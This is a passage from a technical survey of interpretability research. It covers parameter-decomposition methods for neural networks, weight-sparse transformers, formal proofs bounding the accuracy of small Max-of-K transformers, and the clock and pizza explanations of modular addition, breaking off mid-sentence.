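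The second network computes *x* + ReLU(*x*) for each of 100 inputs but has only 50 neurons, so each neuron must help compute several functions. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions. To check these components, the researchers removed half of them at random. The output barely changed in most cases if they kept the component for the active input, and changed a lot if they removed it. Some components also computed part of the function for a second input. This was more common in the third network, which spread the 50 neurons over two layers.

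Each APD component is as large as the network. For the 67-million-parameter language model discussed below, 10,000 components would hold 670 billion numbers. The method also worked only within a narrow range of settings, and the researcher had to guess in advance how many components an input needs (*k*).

### Random ablation in place of attribution

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) removed these obstacles by changing what a part is and how to decide whether it is needed for a given input. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one matrices called subcomponents. These take little memory to store and are simple by construction, so the method no longer needs a simplicity term. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, as superposition requires.

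A small trained function estimates each subcomponent's causal importance on each input, a number *g* between 0 and 1. During training, SPD multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between *g* and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays intact. One with an importance of 0.2 may lose up to four-fifths of its strength, and one with an importance of 0 may vanish or stay or end up anywhere in between. The output should be the same whatever the draw. The objective has four terms:

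1. the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents, as in APD;
2. the difference in output when every subcomponent has its random multiplier;
3. the same difference when only one layer at a time has random multipliers, which gives a less noisy training signal;
4. the sum of all the importances, each raised to a power, which prevents the method from declaring every subcomponent essential.

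On the five-feature network, SPD recovered the columns with almost no shrinkage. The researchers then inserted a layer that copies its two inputs unchanged. APD failed to find the parts of this network, while SPD found the five columns and two more subcomponents for the copying layer. SPD also worked on a network with three layers of neurons, whereas APD had worked poorly on networks with more than two.

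The two methods gave different results for the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons. Both split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 parts, one for each function. APD also split the matrix leading out of the neurons into about 100 parts, but SPD split it into 50 subcomponents that were nearly always active together, which suggests that the matrix is one indivisible mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues, who include three of the original APD researchers, concluded that the earlier result was wrong and blamed a poorly chosen *k*. They admitted that they hadn't originally known which answer to expect. So even in a toy network designed to have known parts, identifying those parts was partly a matter of interpretation, and a decomposition that looked successful didn't settle what they were.

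SPD's results also depend on its settings. If the penalty on importance is too weak, several subcomponents share one function. If it is too strong, the method splits the outgoing matrix into about 100 pieces again, and the reconstruction gets worse. On a toy network, a researcher can adjust the penalty until the expected parts appear, but on a language model, researchers don't know which parts to expect.

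### A whole language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), Goodfire's successor to SPD, which relies much less on chance. VPD still uses random multipliers, but adds others that a second optimiser chooses to damage the output as much as possible. This optimiser can only weaken subcomponents that the method has classified as unimportant, and the decomposition is trained to withstand this damage.

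The test is this demanding because a lookup table could pass a weaker one. Such a table could have one component for each text in the training data, which reproduces the network's output on that text and is marked as important only there. A final component would make everything sum to the original weights. Switching off all the unimportant components together would leave the output exactly right, even though the decomposition explains nothing about the network. It fails when only some of the unimportant components are switched off, because the rest interfere with the important one. If a decomposition passes for every combination of ablations, explanations of single inputs can also be combined, because the components needed for one text don't disturb another.

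VPD's objective has five terms. Two are the output differences under random and under adversarial multipliers, and a third is the sum of the importances. The fourth penalises the size of the remainder left after subtracting the subcomponents from the original weights, which VPD treats as an extra component that must always be removable. The fifth penalises subcomponents that many inputs use, because a rank-one subcomponent can still do two unrelated jobs. This penalty grows slightly faster than the number of uses. It is 100 × log₂ 101, or 666, for one subcomponent with 100 uses, but 567 in total for two with 50 uses each, so the objective favours separating the jobs.

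The team trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on general text and decomposed its 24 non-embedding weight matrices, which contain about 28 million weights. VPD could use up to 38,912 subcomponents and used about 10,000. An average token position needed 205 of these, or 2.1%. The table shows the network's prediction error with different subcomponents switched on. The last column shows the share of the original training computation at which the network had the same error.

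| What is switched on | Loss | Training computation recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The fourth row is the relevant one for a short explanation. With about 205 subcomponents per position, the network still produces recognisable text, but by this measure it has lost most of what it gained in the later part of its training. Methods other than VPD can also give low figures. Replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million entries recovered 10%, although percentages from such different models are hard to compare.

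The adversarial results are weaker. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the output probabilities moved from the original ones, where zero means no change. The distance was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful ablations, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320, at which point the output bore little relation to the original. The search ablated only parts that the decomposition had marked as unimportant, so those marks are not reliable when an adversary chooses the ablations. The researchers don't think complete robustness would be desirable, because an adversary can add up many tiny interferences that never matter in practice, but they have no principled way to say how much robustness is enough. The search can also find a harmful combination of ablations but can't show that no worse one exists, whereas a proof that uses pessimal ablation has to cover the worst case.

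VPD did better than transcoders on feature splitting. It used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents even as the number available varied by a factor of eight, while transcoders used nearly all the entries they had. VPD also lost less accuracy than transcoders for the same number of active parts when each method used its standard training objective. That advantage disappeared when they all used the same objective, although the transcoders adapted less well to tests that differed from their training.

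### Larger models and looser requirements

In the forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team wrote that the approach was now "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) got discouraging results when they tried it in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They used VPD on one matrix from each of three pretrained models, then gave a language model several texts on which a subcomponent was active, plus one intruder, and asked it to identify the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The language model succeeded 37% of the time for GPT-2 small, 20% for Gemma-2-2B and 22% for Qwen-3-8B.

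Their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), scored 68%, 62% and 57%. It trains a sparse autoencoder and a weight decomposition together, so that each dictionary entry switches one rank-one piece of the matrix on or off. One term of the objective requires the dictionary to reconstruct the activations. Another requires the active pieces to reproduce the output of that matrix, whereas VPD's objective uses the output of the whole network. ASPD limits the number of active entries instead of adding a sparsity term. In Qwen-3-8B, removing the pieces most closely linked to one feature affected that feature, relative to others, 6.7 times as strongly as removing random pieces did, compared with 0.9 times for VPD.

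ASPD gets these results with a less demanding objective, which doesn't require the pieces to sum to the original weights or to survive ablation in arbitrary combinations. Cao and colleagues tested both requirements and left them out because the effect on their measures was mixed or harmful. But pieces score well on those measures mostly by being active on similar texts. A method built around a sparse autoencoder should do well at that, and a lookup table might too. Cao and colleagues also ran the competing method, VPD, themselves. Their results are good evidence that VPD doesn't yet transfer easily to larger models, but much weaker evidence that ASPD finds the true mechanisms.

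Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small together, using 442,368 pieces. These matrices contain about 85 million weights, and GPT-2 small appears to be the largest language model decomposed as a whole in this way. The largest decomposed under VPD's stricter requirements is the 67-million-parameter model. The work on Gemma and Qwen covered only single matrices.

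In GPT-2 small, they looked for the name-completing circuit that Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand. Some of the pieces they found respond to repeated names, and removing one pair of pieces from a later head largely suppressed its attention to the repeated name. Other pieces were less specific than those in Wang and colleagues' account. One was active on any token that follows a name, whereas the task requires the token after "John" in particular.

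### Uniqueness, interactions and nonlinear layers

A decomposition that reconstructs the network and survives ablation may still not be unique. In the five-feature network, the copying layer's matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It can be split into one piece for the first number and one for the second, or into one piece for their sum and one for their difference. Both pairs add up to the same matrix, and both are needed on nearly every input. It makes sense to treat the pair as a single component, and in the toy networks the researchers could see which subcomponents belonged together. For language models, VPD includes a clustering procedure based on description length, but the team hasn't tuned it carefully. The procedure also compares importances only at the same token position, so it can miss a mechanism that reads one word and acts on another.

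Interactions between the parts are clearest in attention, where the query-key score is a sum over pairs of one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent. One layer of Goodfire's model uses 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents, which makes 720 pairs for each head, few enough to rank by strength. One query subcomponent is active on forms of "to be" and interacts strongly with two key subcomponents that respond to words such as "it" and "there". Together they help the network recognise phrases like "it is" and "there is". Most of the layer's query and key subcomponents have weights in every head, so analysing one head at a time would miss part of the computation.

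In an MLP layer, the effects of separate parts can't simply be added. Suppose two parts send 3 and −2 to the same neuron. Passed through ReLU separately, they give 3 and 0, which add to 3, but passed through together they give 1. Knowing what each part does alone is therefore not enough, because the result also depends on which other parts are active at the same time. Sparse autoencoders leave these interactions in the next layer unresolved. Transcoders replace the layer with one whose entries do add up, but this changes the function being explained. Parameter decomposition keeps the original nonlinearity but explains little of what it does. Bushnaq and colleagues minimise the description length of the weights used on an input, which they call "merely a proxy measure" for what they want, a short description of the computation. Gross wants to base proofs about larger networks on crosscoders,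 which would require numerical bounds on the same interactions.

### Training networks to have small circuits

One can also train a network so that its computations are less entangled from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with transformers that predict Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily take part in many computations at once, and a reader can follow all of them.

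To isolate circuits, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, a second optimiser learned which neurons and channels to keep by minimising both the error on the task and the size of the circuit. It replaced each of the others with its average value over the training data as a whole, not only over similar prompts. When the researchers instead removed only the circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the task fell severely.

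The sparse networks' circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of dense networks with the same prediction error on code. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The four components at the centre of this circuit have 41 connections to the whole network, so a reader studying them beyond this task would have few other connections to examine.

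Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the preceding tokens, and checks whether the average is high enough. The same signal spread over more tokens gives a smaller average, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the network would fail to close long nested lists correctly. Both this network and dense networks of similar ability failed in this way. This is stronger evidence than a good ablation score, because the researchers used the explanation to predict an error on inputs outside the original test. However, each of the three circuits the team interpreted by hand took about a day of a researcher's work, and the team had picked them because they looked simple.

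Sparsity makes networks less capable. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the network wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both, but Gao and colleagues couldn't go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. Comparing networks with equal prediction error hides this drawback, which shows up in training instead. The researchers describe sparse networks as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think these networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

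They also tried to use a sparse network to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two with "bridges", small maps that translate activations between them before every attention and MLP layer. The aim is for any mixture of dense and sparse layers to give the same output as the dense network. The results were preliminary, and the explanation depends on how well the bridges translate.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tests whether single weights have their own meanings. The researchers studied a sparse network trained on code, a sparse and a dense network trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model with about 70 million parameters. They could individually explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse networks, far more than in the dense ones. Explaining an ordinary model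 with the same procedure would first require a way to split its weights into parts with separate meanings.

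## Turning an explanation into a proof: the Max-of-K experiment

Intervention tests and searches for harmful ablations examine only some cases, while a formal proof covers every input. Computer scientists had mostly proved local properties of neural networks, such as that small changes to one particular input leave the output the same. They usually worked from the architecture alone, without asking what the network had learned. Gross and colleagues wanted a guarantee about a network's performance over all its inputs, and they used a reverse-engineered explanation to make the proof short enough to check.

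Gross told Filan that the project began as an attempt to prove things about networks. Because proofs turned out to be very hard to get, it became a way to measure explanations. One use he has in mind is automated interpretability. OpenAI once used a language model to label another model's neurons, and it is hard to know how far to trust such labels. If an AI system instead returned a proof about the network's accuracy, anyone could grade the system's understanding by the proof's length and the bound it established.

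### The theorem and the two halves of its proof

Take a network M, a distribution D that supplies inputs *t* with their correct labels *l*, and a function *s* that scores the network's output against the label. The theorem states that the expected score is at least some number *b*:

E[*s*(*l*, M(*t*))] ≥ *b*.

In this experiment, *s* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and D makes every possible input equally likely, so *b* is a lower bound on accuracy.

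The proof consists of a program and an argument. The program, or verifier, takes a network's weights and returns a number *b*. The argument shows that, for any weights, *b* is no higher than the expected score. Gross and his co-authors wrote the programs in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, and the arguments on paper. A program that always returns 0 needs only a very short argument, but its bound is vacuous. A program that runs the network on every input and counts the right answers gives the exact accuracy.

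The explanation affects only the design of the program. If a researcher believes that the order of the input numbers doesn't matter, the program can skip most of the work on positions and subtract an allowance for the largest effect they could have. If order does matter in a network, the allowance is large and the program returns a low number, possibly zero, but never one that is too high. The researcher can therefore write the argument once and run the program on any network with the same architecture.

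The argument is short compared with the program's run, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the run alone. They report how the number of steps grows with the size of the network and its inputs, and estimate the number of arithmetic operations for the networks they trained.

These proofs assume exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round their results. The team acknowledges this gap, leaves bounding the rounding error to future work, and expects existing methods to handle it.

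### What the theorem leaves to its specification

The guarantee is only as good as the choice of *s* and D. When the task is to find the largest of four numbers, the right answer to every input is easy to specify. For a language model, someone would first have to define a good answer and the range of texts to cover, and a proof would not show whether those choices were good. A theorem about sequences of four numbers also doesn't guarantee anything about sequences of five.

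An average can hide rare failures, too. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, sequences of four numbers between 0 and 63, so a proof that accuracy is at least 95.3% allows errors on about 787,000 of them. When Filan raised this problem, Gross answered that the proofs divide the inputs into cases and bound each case separately. The same strategy can therefore be used to give some cases more weight, or to test the claim that no input fails, although the bound may be much worse. For instance, the guarantee would be 0% if an adversary chose only sequences from cases that the program couldn't certify.

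### Tightness, the linear baseline and pessimal ablation

The tightness of a bound is *b* divided by the true accuracy. A proof that runs the network on every input has a tightness of 1.

A researcher can also prove a lower bound on accuracy without understanding the network, by running it on some of the inputs and counting the rest as wrong. Checking half the inputs proves a bound of up to 50%. If the researcher checks only inputs that the network gets right, the bound rises linearly with the length of the proof until it reaches the true accuracy. An explanation helps only if it gives a higher bound than this method does for a proof of the same length.

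To get above the line, a proof has to cover inputs that nobody runs. It does this by pessimal ablation, which means assuming the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose the explained part of a network gives the right answer a lead of 12 points over a wrong one. If the unexplained part can shift the lead by at most 5 points, the answer is certain to be right. If it can shift the lead by 15, the program has to count the input as wrong, even if the shift is almost always close to zero and a resampling test would show that the network nearly always succeeds.

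Finding the worst values separately for each input would take too much computation, so the program groups inputs and checks a smaller set of "relaxed" inputs. These are chosen so that if the network succeeds on them, it succeeds on the whole group. A relaxed input may combine values that no real input produces, and a careless choice can make the bound useless. For example, an attention head outputs a weighted average of what it copies from each token, and the worst possible average puts all the weight on the worst token. A program that allowed this would return a bound of 0%, because a network that never attends to the largest number can't output it. The proof must therefore include some facts about how this network distributes its attention.

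### What the networks learned

Gross and colleagues chose about the simplest task and architecture they could, because formal verification takes so much effort even for ordinary software. They trained 151 transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four numbers. Each has about 8,300 weights, with one layer, one attention head, no MLP, and 32 numbers to represent each position. Training used 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the possible ones, and the average accuracy over all sequences was 99.92%.

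The output depends on the query-key part, the output-value part and a direct path on which the last token affects the output without going through attention. Separating the effects of token values from those of positions gives five matrices:

| Matrix | What it determines | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Query-key, tokens | How strongly the last token attends to each token | Nearly rank one, with scores that rise with the size of the token |
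| Query-key, positions | How attention depends on position | Average entry of 0.31; setting the matrix to zero changed accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93% |
| Output-value, tokens | Which answers an attended token supports | A token supports itself by about 21.7 points more than an average alternative |
| Output-value, positions | Which answers a position supports | Negligible |
| Direct path | Which answers the last token supports by itself | Entries of about 2.5 points |

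The best evidence for the attention rule comes from a singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each with a strength called its singular value. In the query-key matrix for tokens, the strongest piece has a singular value of about 7,800 and the next about 13. The strongest piece is almost constant on the query side, so the last number in the sequence hardly affects where the head attends. It rises steadily with the token on the key side, and each step up in size adds about 1.24 to the attention score. Attention weights grow exponentially with the score, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it.

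For the sequence (50, 47, 12, 3), this puts about 98% of the attention on 50. For (50, 49, 12, 3), the share falls to 77%, which is still plenty. Inputs like (50, 49, 49, 49) are the difficult ones, because 50 gets only 53%. With the average figures in the table, 50 leads 49 by about 1.5 points, a lead small enough for the direct path to overturn.

Copying works less well for numbers up to about 6, where a token doesn't always support its own value most strongly. This matters mainly when all four numbers are that small, which happens in only 2,401 of the 16.8 million sequences.

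### Brute force

The brute-force baseline runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences and gives the exact accuracy, 0.9992 on average. Gross and colleagues put its length at about 2⁴⁷ operations, or about 8 million per sequence. This is probably too high, because a network this small should need roughly 70,000 per sequence, for a total of about 2⁴⁰. The proofs described below are far shorter than either figure.

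### The cubic proof

The next proof takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations and gives an average bound of 0.953. Its length grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, while the length of the brute-force proof for four numbers grows with the fifth power. Gross told Filan that the only insight this step needs is that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single token, and everything else can go into the error term.

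The proof relies on "pure" sequences, which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. Take the sequence (12, 50, 31, 7), whose largest number is 50 and whose last is 7. Replacing the 31 with another 12 gives the pure sequence (12, 50, 12, 7), and replacing the 12 with another 31 gives (31, 50, 31, 7). The original sequence can't be worse than both of these, because attention takes a weighted average. To see why, measure how strongly the head favors some wrong answer over the right one. The two fixed tokens contribute −90 with a total weight of 10, one small token contributes 2 with a weight of 1, and another contributes 6 with a weight of 2. The scores are then:

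- two copies of the first small token: (−90 + 4) / 12 = −7.2
- one of each: (−90 + 8) / 13 = −6.3
- two copies of the second: (−90 + 12) / 14 = −5.6

The mixed sequence's score falls between those of the two pure ones, so if both pure scores are safely negative, the mixed score is too. The full proof also handles positions by assuming the worst order of the numbers and the worst positional contribution to the output. These assumptions don't lower the bound much because position hardly matters in these networks.

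The program now has to check only about 179,000 combinations of the largest number, the last number, the other number and how often the other number occurs. It also multiplies out the five matrices once and reuses the results, instead of running the whole network each time.

The program then counts the real sequences that the successful checks cover. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 7, and two of the remaining three places hold numbers below 50. If 45 of the 50 possible smaller numbers pass the check, the program counts 3 × 45² = 6,075 of the 3 × 50² = 7,500 sequences as correct. Only 10% of the checks fail, but the count falls by 19% because the program must exclude every sequence that contains even one failing number. The network may well answer many of those sequences correctly.

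This is still much better than the linear baseline. At 70,000 operations per sequence, 2²⁵ operations are enough to run the network on about 500 sequences, which would prove an accuracy of 0.003%.

### Going below cubic

Gross told Filan that he looks for shorter proofs by first setting a length, such as the square of the vocabulary size, and then working out which distinctions between inputs a proof of that length can still make. A sub-cubic proof can't treat every combination of three tokens separately, as a cubic one can, or do work proportional to the vocabulary size for every pair of tokens. The proof always treats each possible largest number as a separate case, because the network receives each number as an unrelated symbol, and nothing in the input indicates that 50 is close to 49.

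Most of the saving comes from the attention rule. Since attention depends on a number's size and hardly at all on the last token, the program can group all numbers far enough below the largest. It assumes that the head copies the most harmful of them and checks whether the model would still output the largest number. It has to count a sequence as wrong if any smaller number is too close to the largest. For example, if it required every smaller number to be at least 5 below the largest, it could count at most 60⁴ of the 64⁴ sequences (77%) as correct, even if every check succeeded.

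Adding the direct path's effect to that of copying for every combination of largest number, last number and possible answer would again take cubic time, so the program finds the most harmful last number for each possible answer and uses its effect throughout. This loosens the bound only slightly if the direct path's effect is small and nearly the same for every last number.

### The mean+diff trick

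Both shortcuts take the worst of several quantities separately, which can combine values that never occur together. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss with what they call the mean+diff trick. Suppose the program needs the minimum of *f*(*x*, *y*) + *g*(*y*, *z*) but can't afford to go through every combination of *x*, *y* and *z*. Let the functions have these values:

| | *f* | *g* |
|---|---|---|
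| *y* = 0 | 0 | between 9 and 11, depending on *z* |
| *y* = 1 | 10 | between −1 and 1, depending on *z* |

The smallest value of *f* is 0 and the smallest value of *g* is −1, so adding their separate minima gives −1. But *f* is 0 only when *y* = 0, and *g* is −1 only when *y* = 1, so the sum never reaches −1. Its minimum is 9 for either value of *y*.

The trick is to split *g* into its average over *z* and the deviation from that average. The average is 10 when *y* = 0 and 0 when *y* = 1, and it depends only on *y*, so the program can add it to *f* before minimising. This sum is 10 in both cases. The deviation is never lower than −1, so the bound is 10 − 1 = 9, which is exactly right. In general,

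min(*f* + *g*) ≥ min(*f* + mean of *g* over *z*) + min(*g* − mean of *g* over *z*),

and the program never has to consider more than two variables at once.

The inequality holds for any functions, but it helps only if *g* varies a lot with *y* and little with *z*. Researchers use the explanation to find which parts of the network behave this way. On the Max-of-K networks, the trick raised the basic sub-cubic proof's bound from 0.349 to 0.702 while barely lengthening the proof.

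### Avoiding the matrix multiplications

Part of the remaining computation goes to multiplying out the matrices. Since the query-key matrix for tokens is nearly rank one, a program can find its largest rank-one component quickly and bound the rest. The same approach works for the direct path.

For the rest, the team often used a rule that bounds how much the entries within a row can differ, since the network's answer depends only on which output scores highest. Suppose a row (2, −1) multiplies a matrix whose rows are (3, 5) and (1, 4). The entries in these rows differ by 2 and 3, so the entries of the product can differ by at most 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 7. The actual product is (5, 6), whose entries differ by 1. The rule takes less work than the full multiplication, but its bound is loose here because it ignores the signs, which make the two contributions partly cancel.

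Combining these choices gave 100 sub-cubic strategies, and the brute-force and cubic proofs bring the total to 102. The table shows the main ones, with bounds averaged over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy bound | Understanding that makes the saving possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | None |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | The answer comes from attending to one token |
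| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | Attention rises with a token's size, whatever the last token is |
| Low-rank query-key | 2²² | 0.675 | The query-key matrix is nearly rank one |
| Low-rank direct path | 2²¹ | 0.633 | The direct path hardly depends on the last token |
| Both low-rank | 2²¹ | 0.610 | Both of these facts |
| Quadratic query-key | 2²¹ | 0.316 | The leftovers in each query-key factor are small |
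| Quadratic query-key and direct path | 2²¹ | 0.283 | The same, plus a nearly constant direct path |

The sub-cubic proofs take about 2 million operations, enough to run the network on only about 30 sequences, so a bound of 0.70 is impressive. But the other sub-cubic proofs give weaker bounds than the basic one and are hardly shorter, and the low-rank query-key proof is slightly longer. Their only advantage is that their length grows more slowly with the size of the network, and these networks are too small for this to show.

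The bounds also depend heavily on how a program handles the leftovers. When the team bounded the leftovers of the direct path using only their singular values, the low-rank proof guaranteed only about 57 correct sequences out of 16.8 million, rather than 63% of them. The quadratic query-key proof never multiplies the query-key factors together, and its bound falls to 31.6% because worst-case errors compound from one factor to the next.

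### Longer sequences

Four numbers is the longest input for which the brute-force proof was feasible. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks on longer sequences, including some with a vocabulary of 128 numbers, and reused the same proof strategies. These are the results for the original vocabulary of 64:

| Numbers in the sequence | Brute-force operations | Cubic operations | Cubic bound | Sub-cubic bound |
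|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 70.2% |
| 5 | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 94.1% | 70.5% |
| 10 | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 91.4% | 67.4% |
| 20 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 88.4% | 56.1% |

The cubic proof for twenty numbers runs in under two minutes. The brute-force proof would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, so Gross greatly understated the amount when he compared it to training GPT-4 in his interview with Filan. The team could only estimate the networks' true accuracy on these longer sequences by sampling, which gave between 99.5% and 99.9%, but the proofs still cover every sequence. This is the clearest practical success of the approach, although only the inputs are longer, and the networks still have one layer and the same task of finding a maximum.

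### Do shorter proofs need more understanding?

Gross and colleagues defined unexplained dimensionality to compare how much different proofs explain. They divide a proof into parts whose structure it uses and parts it treats as black boxes, which the program has to evaluate. They then count the free numbers needed to describe what the black boxes do. A black box that turns one of 64 tokens into two numbers counts as 128 dimensions.

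In the brute-force proof, the whole network is a black box that gives 64 output scores for each of 2²⁴ sequences, so it has 2³⁰ (about a billion) unexplained dimensions. In the cubic proof, the unexplained dimensions are the entries of the five matrices. Three matrices are 64 × 64 and two are 64 × 4, for a total of 12,800 entries, or about 2¹⁴. The sub-cubic proofs have between 2¹² and 2¹³ unexplained dimensions. Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained.

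The team calls this correlation suggestive, and it isn't much stronger evidence than that. A program has to work through the entries of its black boxes, so fewer entries usually means less work, almost by definition. Most of the correlation comes from the large gaps between the brute-force, cubic and sub-cubic proofs. Among the sub-cubic proofs, length and unexplained dimensionality hardly vary, and the low-rank query-key proof is longer than the basic one despite leaving fewer dimensions unexplained. Unexplained dimensionality also describes the proof more than the network. The brute-force proof has a billion unexplained dimensions, but about 8,300 weights determine everything the network does.

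The individual steps are more convincing. The cubic proof works because attention to one token explains the answer, and the sub-cubic proofs work because token size explains the attention. If either claim were false of a network, the same programs would return much lower bounds.

The part that the team couldn't compress also fits the claim. Every strategy still multiplies out the output-value matrix for tokens, because the team found no way to bound it with less computation. Copying 64 tokens exactly would need a matrix of rank 64, but everything in these networks passes through 32 dimensions, which limits the rank to 32. The network must therefore arrange the tokens so that each one still supports its own answer more than any other. The team could observe that it does this for nearly all tokens, but couldn't explain how the weights achieve it. Trying to shorten the proof exposed this gap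 in an explanation that had seemed complete, "the head copies the token."

### Do more faithful explanations give tighter bounds?

Gross and colleagues tested this on the 151 networks, which follow the rank-one attention rule to different degrees. The strongest piece of the query-key matrix is on average about 620 times as strong as the next, with a standard deviation of 130. The larger this ratio, the more faithful the rank-one explanation. They compared the ratio with the tightness of the bound separately for each type of proof that uses the rank-one approximation, so that the length of the proof stayed roughly fixed.

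Higher ratios went with tighter bounds. The trend was clearest for the strategy that bounds the leftovers by their singular values, where the fitted line is

tightness = 0.00020 × ratio + 0.44, with *R*² = 0.41.

The ratio therefore accounts for 41% of the variation in tightness between networks. The effect is modest, since increasing the ratio by one standard deviation raises the predicted tightness by about 0.026. For longer sequences and the larger vocabulary, *R*² for the same strategy ranged from 0.22 to 0.42. Part of the relationship also follows from how the bound is calculated, because a program that subtracts an allowance for the leftovers subtracts less when they are small. The result confirms that the bound tightens as the quality of an explanation improves, as expected, but it doesn't establish that tightness would rank very different explanations correctly.

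Across all 102 strategies, however, the proofs that use the most understanding have the worst bounds. The team identifies this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are pooled. Shorter proofs discard more detail about the network, which lowers the bound even if the explanation is good. A fair comparison of two explanations therefore has to hold either the proof length or the bound fixed.

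### What the proofs taught about the networks

The proofs reveal some facts about the networks. For example, replacing every row of the direct-path matrix with the average row barely changed the bounds, so the direct path can't depend much on the last token. But Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. They had first found the attention rule and the copying with standard interpretability methods, then used these findings to design the proofs. The proofs in this experiment were a strict test of what the team already believed, and the copying matrix showed that their understanding was incomplete.

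## Explaining a nonlinear layer: modular addition as numerical integration

The Max-of-K networks have no MLP layer, so Gross and colleagues did not have to explain a ReLU. Gross told Filan that nonlinear steps like ReLUs seem to be the hardest parts of a network to compress. Ten 100 × 100 matrices applied in a row reduce to one matrix of 10,000 numbers, but if there is a ReLU between each matrix and the next, a description may need all 100,000 of the original numbers.

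In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal, Gross and colleagues (2024) presented what they call the first case study in rigorously compressing a nonlinear layer. They studied a small transformer that does modular addition and found that its MLP layer works like a method for estimating the area under a curve. They then bounded the error of that estimate without running the layer on every input.

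### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 59, 40 + 30 gives 11, because 70 − 59 = 11. A network for this task receives two numbers *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 58, so there are only 59² = 3,481 possible inputs. For each input, the network gives a score to every possible answer *c*.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. Their account, now known as the clock, places each number on a circle. At frequency 12, for example, adding 1 to a number turns its point by 12/59 of a full circle. If *k* is this angle in radians, the number *a* sits at the angle *ka*, and the network represents it by cos(*ka*) and sin(*ka*). Multiplying such values for *a* and *b* gives the cosine and sine of *k*(*a* + *b*), through formulas such as

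cos(*ka* + *kb*) = cos(*ka*) cos(*kb*) − sin(*ka*) sin(*kb*).

The network then gives each answer *c* the score cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is right.

A single frequency separates the answers poorly. At frequency 12, an answer that is off by 5 scores 0.994, compared with 1 for the right answer, because five steps take the point almost exactly once around the circle. Networks therefore add up the scores from several frequencies. The network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely uses 12, 18, 21 and 22. If all four count equally, the right answer scores 4 and the best wrong answer about 1.9.

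Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described a different algorithm, the pizza, later in 2023. They found it in transformers whose attention is constant, which can only average the points for *a* and *b*. The average lies at the angle *k*(*a* + *b*)/2 or directly opposite, at a distance of |cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)/2)| from the centre. The MLP layer then doubles the angle, and the score becomes

|cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

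The extra factor is a weakness. If *a* and *b* are on opposite sides of the circle, their average is near the centre and the scores for all answers are close to zero. For 40 and 13, the factor is 0.03 at frequency 12, so the network has to rely on the other three frequencies, where the factor is 0.73, 0.34 and 0.98.

Neither account explained how a layer of ReLU neurons produces the required cosines. Nanda and colleagues treated the MLP as a black box, and Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by running the layer on every input. For a layer with 512 neurons and a 128-dimensional input, this takes about 228 million multiplications for each of its two matrices, while reading one matrix and the list of inputs once takes about 69,000 steps.

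### What each neuron computes

Yip and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with four attention heads, constant attention and 512 neurons on 80% of the pairs. The network they examined most closely is correct on all 3,481 pairs. For most of its neurons, one frequency accounts for over 96% of the variation in the input, and one accounts for over 98% of the variation in the output weights. These two frequencies are almost always the same, so the neurons fall into four groups by frequency.

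Within a group, neurons differ mainly in their phase φ, the angle by which a neuron's wave is shifted. Apart from a constant, a neuron's input is

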